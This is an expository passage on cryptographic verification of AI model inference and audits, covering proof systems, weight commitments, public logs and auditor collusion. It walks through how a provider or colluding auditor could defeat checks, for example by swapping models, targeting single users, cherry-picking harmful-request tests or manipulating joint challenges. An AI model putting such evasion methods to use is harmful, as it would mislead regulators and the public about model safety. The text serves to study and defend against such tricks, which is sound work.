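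FlashProve generates its proofs after the model replies, so users don't have to wait for them. The delay is harmless for an audit, but if an attacker has tampered with the model, a user may act on a bad reply before the missing proof reveals the tampering.

*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

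### Attestable and zkLLMPoT

Attestable, a company that launched a competing service in August 2026, published similar speeds. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion weights, with texts of up to about 16,000 tokens. Gemma uses all its weights for every token. Multiplying the weights used per token by the tokens per second gives about 1.6 trillion for Attestable and 1.9 trillion for FlashProve, so the two systems do roughly the same amount of work per second, and Attestable handles texts sixteen times as long.

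For an audit, the difference in openness matters more than the difference in speed, because a publicly verifiable proof is of little use to the public if the method of checking it is unpublished. Attestable states a security level of 100 bits, but noze found that its announcement does not name the proof system or give a soundness analysis, the number of spot checks or the puzzle difficulty. Attestable also released no code or sample proofs.

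*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, is designed more like an audit. The auditor first chooses what to measure and which values are acceptable. The measure could be how well the model predicts a set of texts, how much its performance differs between two groups, or how it responds to dangerous requests. The company then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts. The auditor receives only the final value, whereas a FlashProve audit would publish every answer.

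Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took under half a second for texts of 512 tokens. These times cover the network's main operations, measured separately, so they are less informative than FlashProve's times about how long a complete proof takes.

Anyone can check the arithmetic in such a proof, but not the order of events around it. The proof would be just as valid if the company had seen the test texts before it made its commitment. To rule that out, a reader needs separate evidence of when the company published its commitment and when the auditor chose the texts.

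### What a stranger still has to trust

The security of a public proof depends on its hash function or its setup. If someone later breaks the hash function, anyone could forge proofs from then on, and an old proof would be convincing only if the reader could tell that it existed before the break. An auditor who took part in a live session does not have this problem, because nobody can cheat in a session that has already ended. If a setup hides τ in an exponent, a large quantum computer could work out τ from the published values. Hash functions should resist such an attack better, and Razzaq notes that Anthropic claims security against quantum computers for FlashProve.

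The reader must also trust the circuit, the list of arithmetic conditions that represents the model in the proof. If the circuit is missing a necessary condition, the company can prove false results without breaking any cryptography. For example, without the requirement that a number's digits form a value below the modulus, every reader's software would accept some false ReLU results. The company knows its model best and is likely to write the circuit, so somebody else needs to review it. In *zkLLMPoT*, the company must finalize the circuit before seeing the test texts, and the auditor recomputes the lookup tables instead of accepting the company's copies.

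A bug that makes the verifier accept invalid proofs is as useful to a cheat as a leaked key. FlashProve comes with a fast verifier written in C++ and a slow one written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Its developers proved in Lean that the slow verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, and a reader who doubts the fast one's result can check it with the slow one.

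The theorem still has to describe the right system. FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs), and Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that they match. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the intended claims by hand. This check matters more because Anthropic's AI model, Claude, helped build the system, and the team found its choices hard to audit. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake there cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, so the company has good reason to inspect that program.

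Finally, the reader needs the commitment that belongs to the model on sale. A company could give the regulator one commitment and the newspapers another, so someone has to vouch for the right one.

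## What the verifier must know about the weights

A sum-check proof of a matrix product comes down to one number that depends on the weights. In the earlier example modulo 101, the weight matrix was W = [[3, 5], [2, 7]]. When the challenge was 8, the auditor needed the value

W(2, 8) = 7 × 3 − 8 × 5 − 14 × 2 + 16 × 7 = 65.

Every weight in the matrix contributes to this number. Multiplying it by 43, the matching value for the inputs, gave 68 instead of the 60 that the company's false polynomial required.

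If the auditor had accepted the company's W(2, 8) without evidence, the company could have given 93 instead of 65. The false product would then have passed, because 93 × 43 is 60 modulo 101, and the company would not have needed to predict the challenge. The auditor must therefore either compute W(2, 8) from the weights or get a proof that it is consistent with a commitment.

### An auditor who has the weights

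Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, consider a client who rents a cloud server to run a neural network and suspects that the server may save money by running a simpler one. Both sides know the weights, so the client itself evaluates the weight polynomial at the end of each layer's sum-check.

This evaluation takes about as much work as running the network on one input, so the client gains only if it checks many inputs together. In tests on networks with three and four layers, the client did 8 to 80 times less work than it would have done by running the network itself. Proving added less than 5 per cent to the server's work, and the two sides exchanged less than 8 kilobytes. However, the networks had to square each unit's total instead of using a function such as ReLU, except in the last layer, which the client computed itself.

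The client needs no secret key and doesn't have to trust anyone about which model it is checking. But it has to store the whole model, and the method offers no privacy, so today it would suit models with public weights. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass have developed CommitLLM for these models. A customer who pays for Llama 70B, for example, normally can't tell whether the provider used those weights or changed the reply afterwards. CommitLLM makes the provider commit to its work so that an auditor can check it later.

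An auditor could also borrow secret weights for a day. It would choose the challenges for a thousand future proofs, evaluate the weight polynomials at those points, and return the weights. For a model with a hundred matrices, it would then need to store only 100,000 numbers and a short seed for regenerating the challenges. Each set of challenges and values would work for only one proof, and the auditor would have to keep it secret until that proof. Others could not check the stored numbers without the weights, so they would have to trust the auditor's calculation.

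### Looking up a few weights

Anchuri and colleagues designed a protocol in which the auditor sees only a small part of the model for each answer:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, built as a tree of hashes so that it can reveal individual weights later.
2. For each question, the company runs the model and commits in the same way to every intermediate value. It sends the auditor this second commitment and the answer.
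3. The auditor replies with a random number, which selects a path through the network. The path starts at one unit of the output layer, moves to one of the units that feed into it, and continues back to the input.
4. For every unit on the path, the company reveals the unit's value, the values that feed into it and the weights on those connections. The auditor checks the hashes and recalculates the unit's value.

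Checking one random unit would be simpler but could easily miss a substitution, because similar models often behave almost identically in their early layers. A path always includes the later layers, where the differences are larger, and it ends at the input, which the company cannot change.

The company does very little extra work. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. On the same machine, zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, needed 388 seconds to prove the whole computation. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but the proof was about 3.4 megabytes, compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes. Newer zero-knowledge systems such as FlashProve are much faster than zkLLM, but they still take far longer to prove an answer than the model takes to compute it.

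This faster check gives a weaker guarantee. With the small matrix W and the input (1, 6), the correct output is (33, 44). If the company reports (33, 45), the auditor finds the error only if the path begins at the second unit. In a layer with 4,096 units, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding a single false value. If the company falsified one value in each of 10,000 answers, the auditor would have about a 91 per cent chance of catching it. If it did so in only 100 of them, the chance would be about 2 per cent.

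The protocol is much better at detecting a company that runs another model, because a large share of the values are then wrong. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version, whose weights differ from it by about 5 per cent on average, and found measurable differences on every path they tested. They also tried to construct intermediate values that would support an answer from another source, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. They tried only particular attacks, though, and the paper leaves open whether the method can stop an arbitrary forger. The auditor must also tolerate small rounding differences, which a forger may be able to exploit.

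This protocol does not keep the model secret. About half of each 3.4-megabyte proof consists of weights and the hashes that authenticate them. Ten thousand proofs would contain more of this data than the model's 14 gigabytes of weights, although many weights would appear repeatedly. The company could instead prove in zero knowledge that the values on the path are consistent. That should still take less work than proving the whole computation, but Anchuri and colleagues leave it to future work.

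A secure version without a live auditor is also an open problem. If a hash chose the path, the company could retry in private until the path missed its false values. For now, the protocol is suited to cases where the auditor asks many questions or the company faces a heavy penalty for a single failed check.

### Holding only a commitment

In current zero-knowledge systems, the auditor sees none of the weights. At the end of the sum-check, the company supplies the value 65 for W(2, 8) and proves that the committed polynomial has this value at that point. This proof, called an opening, can use the division by X − z described earlier or spot checks on a hashed table.

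An auditor can thus check a model with hundreds of billions of weights while storing a commitment of a few dozen bytes.

The kind of commitment determines whether other people can refer to the same model. In a VOLE proof, the company commits to each weight with a tag that works for only one auditor. In the earlier example, an auditor with D = 10 held the key 70 for the value 5, whose tag was 20. Suppose this value is a weight, and the company instead commits to 8 with a second auditor, whose D is 30. If the tag is 12, the second auditor's key is 12 + 30 × 8 = 252, or 50 modulo 101. A weight of 5 with a tag of 1 would also give 50, so even if the two auditors shared everything they held, they could not tell from their keys that the company had used two different weights.

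The auditors could ask the same questions in both sessions and compare the answers. Different answers would show that the model had been substituted, but matching answers would not rule this out, since two models can give the same answers to those questions and different answers to others.

A published commitment avoids this problem. The auditor reports that the model with commitment c scored 91 per cent, the regulator approves c, and each customer receives proofs that refer to c. They can confirm that they mean the same model just by comparing a short string. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for an insurance company that decides claims with a secret model. The auditor can sign the commitment, and the company then proves to each customer that the approved model made the decision.

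*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that proves a diagnosis to both a patient and an insurer. Commitments fix the diagnostic model and the patient's data without revealing either. If the hospital used only private tags, it could give each a result from a different model.

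A public commitment does not require a publicly verifiable proof. Tan, Gascón and colleagues note in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a prover can commit first and prove later with either short public proofs or VOLE. If a company links each auditor's private tags to one published commitment, as Mystique allows, two auditors can know they tested the same model, but neither can prove its result to the other.

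### Connecting the commitment to the model in use

Anchuri and colleagues assume that the published commitment is correct when training ends. In practice, someone has to verify that it matches the model customers use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, identifies this check as a promising early use for proofs of inference. An auditor or user could find out whether a running model is the one outside evaluators tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

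The most direct solution is to prove the answers that customers receive. The company doesn't need to prove all of them if customers can demand proofs of randomly chosen answers once the answers can no longer be changed. If the company used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its answers, a random sample of 1,000 would include none of those answers only about once in 23,000 times.

Random sampling works badly when the company targets very few people. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a provider could alter a model's behaviour for one demographic group, one political party or even one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. If one customer out of a million gets different answers, a sample of 1,000 will probably miss that person. Targeted customers are protected only if they can demand proofs of their own answers.

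The company might also leave the weights alone and add hidden instructions to a customer's question. A proof that the committed weights produced the reply could still be valid. To rule this out, the proof has to cover the complete input. If the company wants to keep its standing instructions secret, it can commit to them as well and prove that it added nothing else. The same applies to any filter that changes the model's reply.

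Remote attestation makes this connection with less overhead, since the hardware certifies which software it started. But Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in secure hardware, notes that attestation covers only the machine's state at launch. Its Modelwrap system therefore binds the server to a public commitment to the weights, and the customer's software checks that the server is using them.

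With attestation, customers have to trust the hardware maker and how it manages its keys. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are typically unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

### Updates and a public log

If a company changes even one weight, it needs a new commitment, and the old audit no longer covers the model. Versions of a model with weights rounded to 4 bits and 8 bits also need separate commitments. Repeating the audit may take much longer than computing the new commitment, which FlashProve does in less than an hour even for a very large model.

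The company can prove that it produced the new weights from the old ones by a particular training procedure, but this doesn't prove that the new model would get the same score. A regulator could allow small updates on this basis for a limited time, then require a new audit.

Two commitments to the same weights can also differ, because each includes its own random string. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that the weights haven't changed, so the old audit still applies.

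If the company shows the regulator one commitment and some customers another, everyone's proofs will be valid, and they will notice only if they compare commitments.

A public log would let them do this easily. Web browsers already rely on such logs, under a system called Certificate Transparency, to expose certificates that someone has secretly issued for a website. An AI company would enter each commitment with the product's name and the date. The log's operator would join the entries in a tree of hashes and publish the final hash, which changes if anyone deletes or alters an entry.

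The customer's software could then reject every proof whose commitment is missing from the log. A company that wanted to give one person a different model would have to add that model's commitment to the public log. This works only if somebody watches for unexplained entries and the rules specify how many versions of a product a company may offer at once. The log's operator could also show different logs to different people. To prevent this, several independent organisations could sign the final hash each day, after checking that the new log contains all the old entries.

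### The weights first, then the test

The log also provides evidence of the order of events, which the proof cannot. If it shows that the company entered its commitment on Monday, and a public random beacon selected the test questions on Tuesday, the company did not choose its weights to suit that selection. The company could still have tuned the model to the whole question bank if it had a copy, so it must not have seen the bank before committing to the weights.

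Luck and colleagues found that when a provider knows the audit data in advance, a model can score over 99 per cent in the audit but less than 30 per cent on fresh examples of the same kind. To prevent this, they propose that the auditor draw fresh test data, independent of the model and its training data, only after the provider has committed to the weights.

With 10,000 independent examples, the measured accuracy will differ from the true accuracy by more than two percentage points in fewer than one audit in a thousand. This holds only for the kind of question the auditor samples. If customers use the model for something else, its accuracy may be quite different.

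The company must also say in advance which commitment the test is for. Otherwise it could enter a thousand models in the log, run the test questions on all of them and submit only the one that scored highest. If each model's true accuracy were 91 per cent and their errors were unrelated, the best score on 10,000 questions would be about 92 per cent by chance. Once the company has seen the questions, the auditor needs new ones to test the next version.

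Proofs of training have a similar problem with the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. A company can train many models with different seeds, keep the one it prefers, and still have a valid proof that it followed the training procedure. Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models with different seeds and found that choosing among them could reverse up to 13.4 per cent of the confident predictions.

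If each auditor chose the seed, the company would have to retrain the model for every new auditor, which it cannot afford. A random beacon could supply one seed for everyone, but the auditors would then have to trust the beacon. Tan and colleagues avoid the seed by proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one for the committed training data, however the company found it. They tested their system on two simple kinds of model, logistic regression and support vector machines. The method depends on the training problem having a single best solution, which is not generally true of large language models.

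## Collusion between the model's owner and the verifier

Soundness protects a verifier from a dishonest prover, but it doesn't protect the people who rely on the verifier if the verifier is also dishonest. An AI company and its auditor may both profit from a good score while harming the regulator and the public.

### Who can deceive whom

With a designated-verifier proof, the auditor can write a passing transcript alone or publish a score without holding a session. It could also help the company cheat by leaking its own secrets or challenges, but collusion doesn't require this. Outsiders therefore have to trust the auditor unless they helped choose the challenges while the session was running.

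The proof still helps third parties if the auditor is honest, because they then know that the company did not fool the auditor by running a different model from the one it committed to. They have to trust the auditor's honesty and security, but not its ability to detect a substituted model.

When a proof is publicly verifiable, the auditor can't help the company pass off a false computation, because the auditor has no secret that would help forge the proof. If the system has a trusted setup, the company would need the help of everyone who took part in the setup to forge a proof. Together they could deceive honest auditors as well as the public.

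An honest auditor can cause the same harm as a corrupt one if someone steals its key. If an intruder gives the company a copy of the stored row s, the auditor will unknowingly vouch for false answers. When the auditor discovers the theft, it has to discard all results since the key was copied, and it may not know when that was. Drawing a new D for each session limits the damage, but an intruder who still has access to the machine can read each new one. An intruder could also make the auditor's software accept an invalid public proof, but anyone who checked the same file on another machine would find that it was invalid.

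The auditor can also turn against the company. If a rival pays the auditor to forge a transcript with a very low score, the company can only deny that the session took place. A public proof protects the company because the auditor cannot prove a false low score either.

| Who works together | Designated-verifier proof | Publicly verifiable proof |
|---|---|---|
| Company and auditor | They can report any score to outsiders | A false score still fails the check |
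| Company and someone who stole the auditor's key | The auditor accepts false scores and vouches for them | There is no secret key to steal |
| Company and every participant in a trusted setup | No effect if the auditor made its own key | Everyone accepts false scores, except in systems without such a setup |
| Auditor and a rival of the company | They can invent a bad score | They cannot prove a false score |
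| Company and whoever chooses the test | The auditor accepts a true but misleading score | Everyone accepts a true but misleading score |

### Do public proofs replace trust in auditors?

The first row of the table suggests that the public could stop relying on auditors if companies published their proofs. The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone can check a public proof without a secret and without the auditor's help.
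2. If a proof passes, the stated computation really gave the stated result.
3. Somebody independent of the company and the auditor will check it.
4. The stated computation answers the question that the public cares about, such as whether the model on sale is safe.

If all four are true, the public doesn't need to trust the auditor.

Anyone can check the proof if the checking software is public. But a proof that passes can still support a false claim if the hash function, the setup or the circuit is flawed. Readers have to trust whoever reviewed these, which means trusting the auditor if the auditor was the only reviewer. An independent check of the proof itself is easier to get. One honest checker is enough, because others can repeat a failed check.

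A valid proof can still mislead if the company and the auditor collude in choosing the test inputs. Suppose a regulator approves a model if it gives dangerous answers to at most 1 per cent of the harmful requests in a test, which are drawn from a bank of 10,000. The company privately runs all 10,000, finds that its model answers 400 of them (4 per cent) dangerously, and tells the auditor which ones. For the official test, the auditor picks 995 requests that the model handles safely and 5 that it does not, because a perfect score might look suspicious. The company then publishes a proof that the committed model gave dangerous answers to 5 of these 1,000 requests, or 0.5 per cent.

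The proof is valid and the statement is true, so every reader's check will pass. But the auditor's choice of requests could have given the same model any score from 0 to 40 per cent, so the result provides almost no evidence about the model. If the auditor had drawn the 1,000 requests at random, the model would have given about 40 dangerous answers, with a chance of less than one in ten million of giving 10 or fewer.

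The auditor could have helped in other ways:

- **The threshold.** It could run a fair test, see the result of 4 per cent, and then set the limit at 5 per cent.
- **The circuit.** The proved computation may include the rule that decides which answers count as dangerous. A rule that only looks for a few forbidden words would miss most of them.
- **The commitment.** It could test a more cautious version of the model than the one on sale, and put that version's commitment in its report.

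Designers have to simplify a governance problem to turn it into something a computer can verify. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) makes the broader argument that they do so in ways that dishonest developers can exploit. The result may be misplaced trust in the verification itself. In the example, a reader who sees a valid proof may be less inclined to ask where the 1,000 requests came from.

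Publishing the proof makes this collusion easier to discover if the company also publishes the test. Critics can ask why the auditor chose those requests, and can themselves try the other 9,000 on the product. But auditors often have good reason to keep harmful requests secret, so readers may see only a cryptographic commitment to the test.

### Taking choices away from the auditor

Giving the auditor fewer decisions prevents some of these tricks. A random beacon can select the test questions, and Couteau and colleagues also propose that the parties fix in advance the evaluation rule and a program that generates the questions. They suggest using a public lottery as the beacon, because anyone who could rig one could normally profit from it directly.

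This prevents the auditor from picking questions, but a colluding pair could still choose a convenient program. If the program misrepresents 2 per cent of cases, the overall score can be wrong by at most 2 percentage points. But if all of those cases concern a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the score for that group can be wrong by 20 points. Couteau and colleagues' protocols don't check how closely the generated questions resemble real ones.

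When a test set consists of questions from real users, someone has to collect them. If several auditors want to share that test set, they have to trust whoever collected it, which Couteau and colleagues consider a much stronger and less reasonable assumption than trusting a lottery.

Keeping the test secret from the company helps only if the auditor doesn't reveal it. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), the company commits to its answers to a large set of candidate questions, and the auditor retrieves some of them without revealing which. To cheat, the company must therefore change its answers to a substantial share of the candidates. If the auditor tells the company which answers it will retrieve, the company needs to change only those. Even with an honest auditor, passing the test may mean little if the candidate questions are unrepresentative.

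The reference list of approved models also needs an independent keeper. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. An agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list that others use to verify its system. According to the paper, it would be better for a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to keep the list.

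### The honest-but-curious auditor

Scaramuzza and colleagues assume that the auditor is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Zero knowledge limits what the auditor can learn, but they rely on its motives to keep it honest. They call this the standard assumption for audits in which the verifier has no incentive to forge proofs.

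It is reasonable to assume that the auditor won't collude with the model's owner when the auditor itself would suffer from a false result. A hospital that tests a diagnostic model before buying it has no reason to help the seller cheat, and neither does an insurer that will have to pay for the model's mistakes. A regulator that runs the test with its own staff has almost as little reason, although officials may be under political pressure to approve a product. The assumption is much less reasonable when the company chooses and pays the auditor, and other people are harmed by a wrong result.

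In Scaramuzza and colleagues' credit-scoring example, the auditing company could not forge the proofs by itself, because they are publicly verifiable. It also doesn't choose the inputs, since the regulator validates those. Under the framework, a setup ceremony is trusted only if the public could observe it. But the auditor still decides whether the proved statement matches what the regulation requires, and it could issue a certificate without a valid proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge that proofs shift trust rather than eliminate it.

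*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) tests whether a company's model favours one group of clients over another, using a key held by an auditor. It protects the company's secrets even from an auditor who breaks the rules, but it assumes that the company, the auditor and the clients do not collude. Without this assumption, the auditor could give its key to the company, and the company could also cheat with the help of clients alone.

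Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of 5,000 men and 40 per cent of 5,000 women. It then invents 2,500 women with excellent finances, and its model approves them all. This brings the approvals for women to 4,500 of 7,500, or 60 per cent, so the record no longer shows a gap. The proof would be valid because the model did make those decisions. Spot checks would not expose the invented applicants either, as they would confirm that each one received the recorded answer.

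### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

The best evidence on how auditors behave when their clients pay them comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules already required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

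Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of the 473 plants in the trial, they randomly selected about half for the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about 900 dollars at the time. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit cost.
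- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent.

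Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system. In response, the plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The trial introduced the new rules as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues expect that repeat readings alone would have had little effect, since plants could still have hired auditors known for leniency.

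Who should pay auditors is also disputed in the market for carbon offsets, where companies fund projects that are supposed to reduce emissions elsewhere. *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of issued credits might not reflect real reductions. In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra, which runs a large certification programme for offsets, rejects the conclusion that auditors hired by project developers cannot be independent. It points out that the party seeking certification pays in almost every regulated industry, and argues that oversight matters more than who pays. The Gujarat trial partly supports both sides, because it changed who paid and increased oversight at the same time. It also shows that oversight on paper is not enough, because the old system had plenty of it.

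Collusion could be easier to catch in an AI audit than in a pollution audit. Emissions vary from day to day, so a repeat reading never matches exactly. A committed model that runs in exact arithmetic always gives the same output for the same input, so a second auditor can check a claimed score precisely. If the proofs are public, the second auditor doesn't need the company's cooperation, and neither auditor can invent a result.

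Plants in Gujarat also knew the date of the auditor's visit in advance under both systems, so they could run their filters properly on that day. Public proofs would not have solved this problem. A reading from such a visit can be accurate but unrepresentative, like the valid proof about the 1,000 chosen requests. Someone therefore has to check how the auditor chose the test as well as whether the result is correct.

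The trial also covered only one state, and most of the plants made textiles. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the people who repeat the readings begin to collude with the auditors.

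## Sharing the verifier's role among several parties

Several arrangements fall between a proof that only one auditor can check and a proof that anyone can check. Some split the verifier's role among a group, while others rely on a public source of random numbers, competing servers or a protected chip. All of them aim to make outsiders less dependent on a single auditor's honesty.

### Drawing the challenge together

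Suppose a regulator, a consumer group and an audit firm all want to rely on one sum-check session. They can draw each challenge together by adding three numbers, one from each party, but if they announce the numbers in turn, the last party can choose its number to control the total. In the earlier example modulo 101, the forged polynomial passes only if the challenge is 7. If the regulator announces 17 and the consumer group 58, the total so far is 75. An audit firm that colludes with the company can then announce 33, because 75 + 33 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Yang and Wang describe this kind of attack on an earlier protocol in *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proofs to Multiple Verifiers*.

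Commitments prevent the attack:

1. Each participant picks a random number and publishes a hash of its name, the number and a long random string.
2. The company sends its polynomial for the round.
3. Once all the hashes and the polynomial are public, the participants reveal their numbers and strings.
4. Everyone checks the hashes and adds up the numbers.

If the audit firm has committed to 90, the challenge is 17 + 58 + 90 = 165, or 64 modulo 101. The random string in each commitment keeps the number hidden until the commitment is opened, as it does in a commitment to weights.

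One honest participant is enough to make the challenge random. Suppose that only the regulator is honest. The other two have committed to 58 and 90, which add up to 47 modulo 101, without knowing the regulator's number. Each number the regulator could draw, from 0 to 100, gives a different total modulo 101, so every challenge is equally likely. The regulator can therefore be as sure of the result as if it had drawn the challenge alone. If all three sign the record of the session, an outsider who trusts any one of them can rely on it too, because all three would have had to collude to fake the session.

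The last participant can still influence the result in one way, by refusing to reveal its number. Once the audit firm has seen 17 and 58, it knows that the challenge will be 64 if it reveals its own number. If the rules exclude anyone who refuses, the firm can change the challenge to 75 by staying silent, which gives the company a second chance. Ten colluding participants who all wait until the end can choose among 1,024 totals. In a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, this raises the company's chance of cheating successfully in one round to only about 1 in 10¹⁵. But the choice matters if the same draw selects the test questions, because the colluders could then pick the most favourable of 1,024 sets.

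The group can instead cancel the session when someone refuses and exclude that participant from the next one. Colluders then lose a member each time they force a new draw. Alternatively, each participant can divide its number into shares and give them to the others, who can reconstruct it if necessary. But if enough of the others collude, they can also reconstruct an honest participant's number too early, so one honest participant is no longer enough.

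### Waiting for a public beacon

If a random beacon supplies the challenges, people who were not present can check the proof later. In each round, the company hashes its polynomial and enters the hash in a public, timestamped log. The beacon's next value then becomes the challenge. After the last round, the company publishes all its messages, and anyone can compare them with the log, look up the beacon's values and repeat the auditor's checks.

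The proof convinces everyone who trusts the log's timestamps and believes the company did not learn the beacon's values early. If several organisations run the beacon by the commit-and-reveal procedure, one honest organisation is enough to keep the values unpredictable. The log must also be reliable, because an operator who backdated an entry would let the company write its polynomial after seeing the challenge.

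This method needs the hash function only to stop the company from changing a message after entering it in the log, whereas the Fiat–Shamir transformation treats the hash as a source of random challenges. The company also can't retry in private, because each attempt needs its own log entry. It could enter many false polynomials before the same beacon value and later show only the one that passed, but the 2⁴⁰ attempts that one machine could make offline in 18 minutes would leave about a trillion entries.

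The drawback is that the company has to wait for the beacon. The live proof for a model with a hundred matrix products took 1,200 rounds, which would take an hour if the beacon published a value every 3 seconds. At that rate, a proof with 2,000 sum-checks of 15 rounds each would need 30,000 values and take 25 hours if the company ran the sum-checks one after another. The wait doubles if the company has to skip every other value to allow for inaccurate clocks.

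Batching can remove most of this delay, because many sum-checks can share one beacon value. In the layer-by-layer proof, each sum-check starts from the claim left by the one before, so the company must run them in order. If it commits to all the intermediate matrices at the start, it can run the 2,000 sum-checks in parallel and log a single hash per round for all of them. The 15 rounds then take 45 seconds, although the company needs more beacon values for the starting points and for opening its commitments.

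The same values can also serve all 10,000 questions in a test. The company must then store the intermediate values for every question until the end, or recompute them when needed. It could save time by using the beacon for the first challenge only and hashes for the rest, but it could then retry the later rounds in private.

### One key in several hands

Joint draws and beacons make the random values public, so neither works for proofs in which the verifier holds a lasting secret. Jakobsson and colleagues extended their 1996 designated-verifier proof to a group by splitting the secret key among its members. The company proves that "the score is 91 per cent, or I know the group's secret key". The group's public key is the product of its members' public keys, and its secret key is the sum of their secret keys, though no member needs to know this sum.

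In the earlier example modulo 23, the auditor had the secret key 7 and the public key 13. If a second verifier has the secret key 9, its public key is 2⁹, or 6 modulo 23. The group's public key is 13 × 6 = 78, which is 9 modulo 23. Its secret key is 7 + 9 = 16, or 5 modulo 11, which matches the public key because 2⁵ is 9 modulo 23.

The proof convinces each verifier whose own key is safe, even if all the others collude with the company. It does not convince outsiders, because the verifiers could have forged it together. According to Jakobsson and colleagues, they could do this without revealing their keys to one another.

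The verifier who publishes its key last can cheat by choosing that key after seeing the others. After seeing the first verifier's key, 13, the second verifier could publish 18. The group's key would then be 13 × 18 = 234, or 4 modulo 23. The second verifier could forge proofs alone because it chose 18 to make the group's secret key 2. With numbers of realistic size, however, it would not know the secret key that belongs to 18, so the group can stop this attack by making every member prove that it knows its own secret key.

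An outsider might still find the proof convincing if forging it takes all the verifiers and one of them could not have helped. *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures* (Damgård, Haagh and colleagues) gives the example of an official who sends three reporters a signed message about a colleague's bribe. The colleague knows that one of the reporters was undercover and unreachable at the time. If forging the signature takes all three reporters, the colleague can conclude that it is genuine.

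Their signatures avoid this problem because any subset of the reporters can make an imitation that looks genuine to outsiders, though a reporter who didn't take part can still recognise it as an imitation. The signatures are also consistent, so if one reporter can verify a message, the others can too. Without consistency, a dishonest official could trick one newspaper into printing a story that the other two could not confirm.

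These properties make the signatures longer. A group of n reporters has 2ⁿ subsets, and each subset's imitation must pass the check for its own members and fail for everyone else, so someone who held all the keys could work out which subset made an imitation. A signature therefore needs at least about n bits.

Anyone can check a proof in the 1996 scheme, because the check uses only public keys. This property, which Damgård and colleagues treat as a weakness and remove, can be an advantage in a public audit. If a regulator, a consumer group and a rival company each hold part of the verifier's secret key, the proof will convince any reader who trusts at least one of them not to help with a forgery. If one of them deletes its part, nobody can forge proofs any more. The reader then relies on the same assumption as after a setup ceremony, that at least one participant deleted its secret.

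### Proofs to a group with an honest majority

Sharing a key this way does not make proving faster if the company builds the proof on a publicly verifiable system. *Feta* (Baum, Jadoul and colleagues, 2022) is designed to keep the speed of designated-verifier proofs while spreading the verifier's role over a group. It uses Shamir secret sharing, as do Yang and Wang.

To commit to the value 5 modulo 101, the company picks a random slope, such as 20, and gives each verifier the height of the line 5 + 20X at a different point. Verifiers 1 to 5 receive 25, 45, 65, 85 and 4. One share reveals nothing about the 5, because every possible committed value has a line that passes through that point, but two shares determine the line and therefore the 5. The verifiers can add committed values by adding their shares, without exchanging messages.

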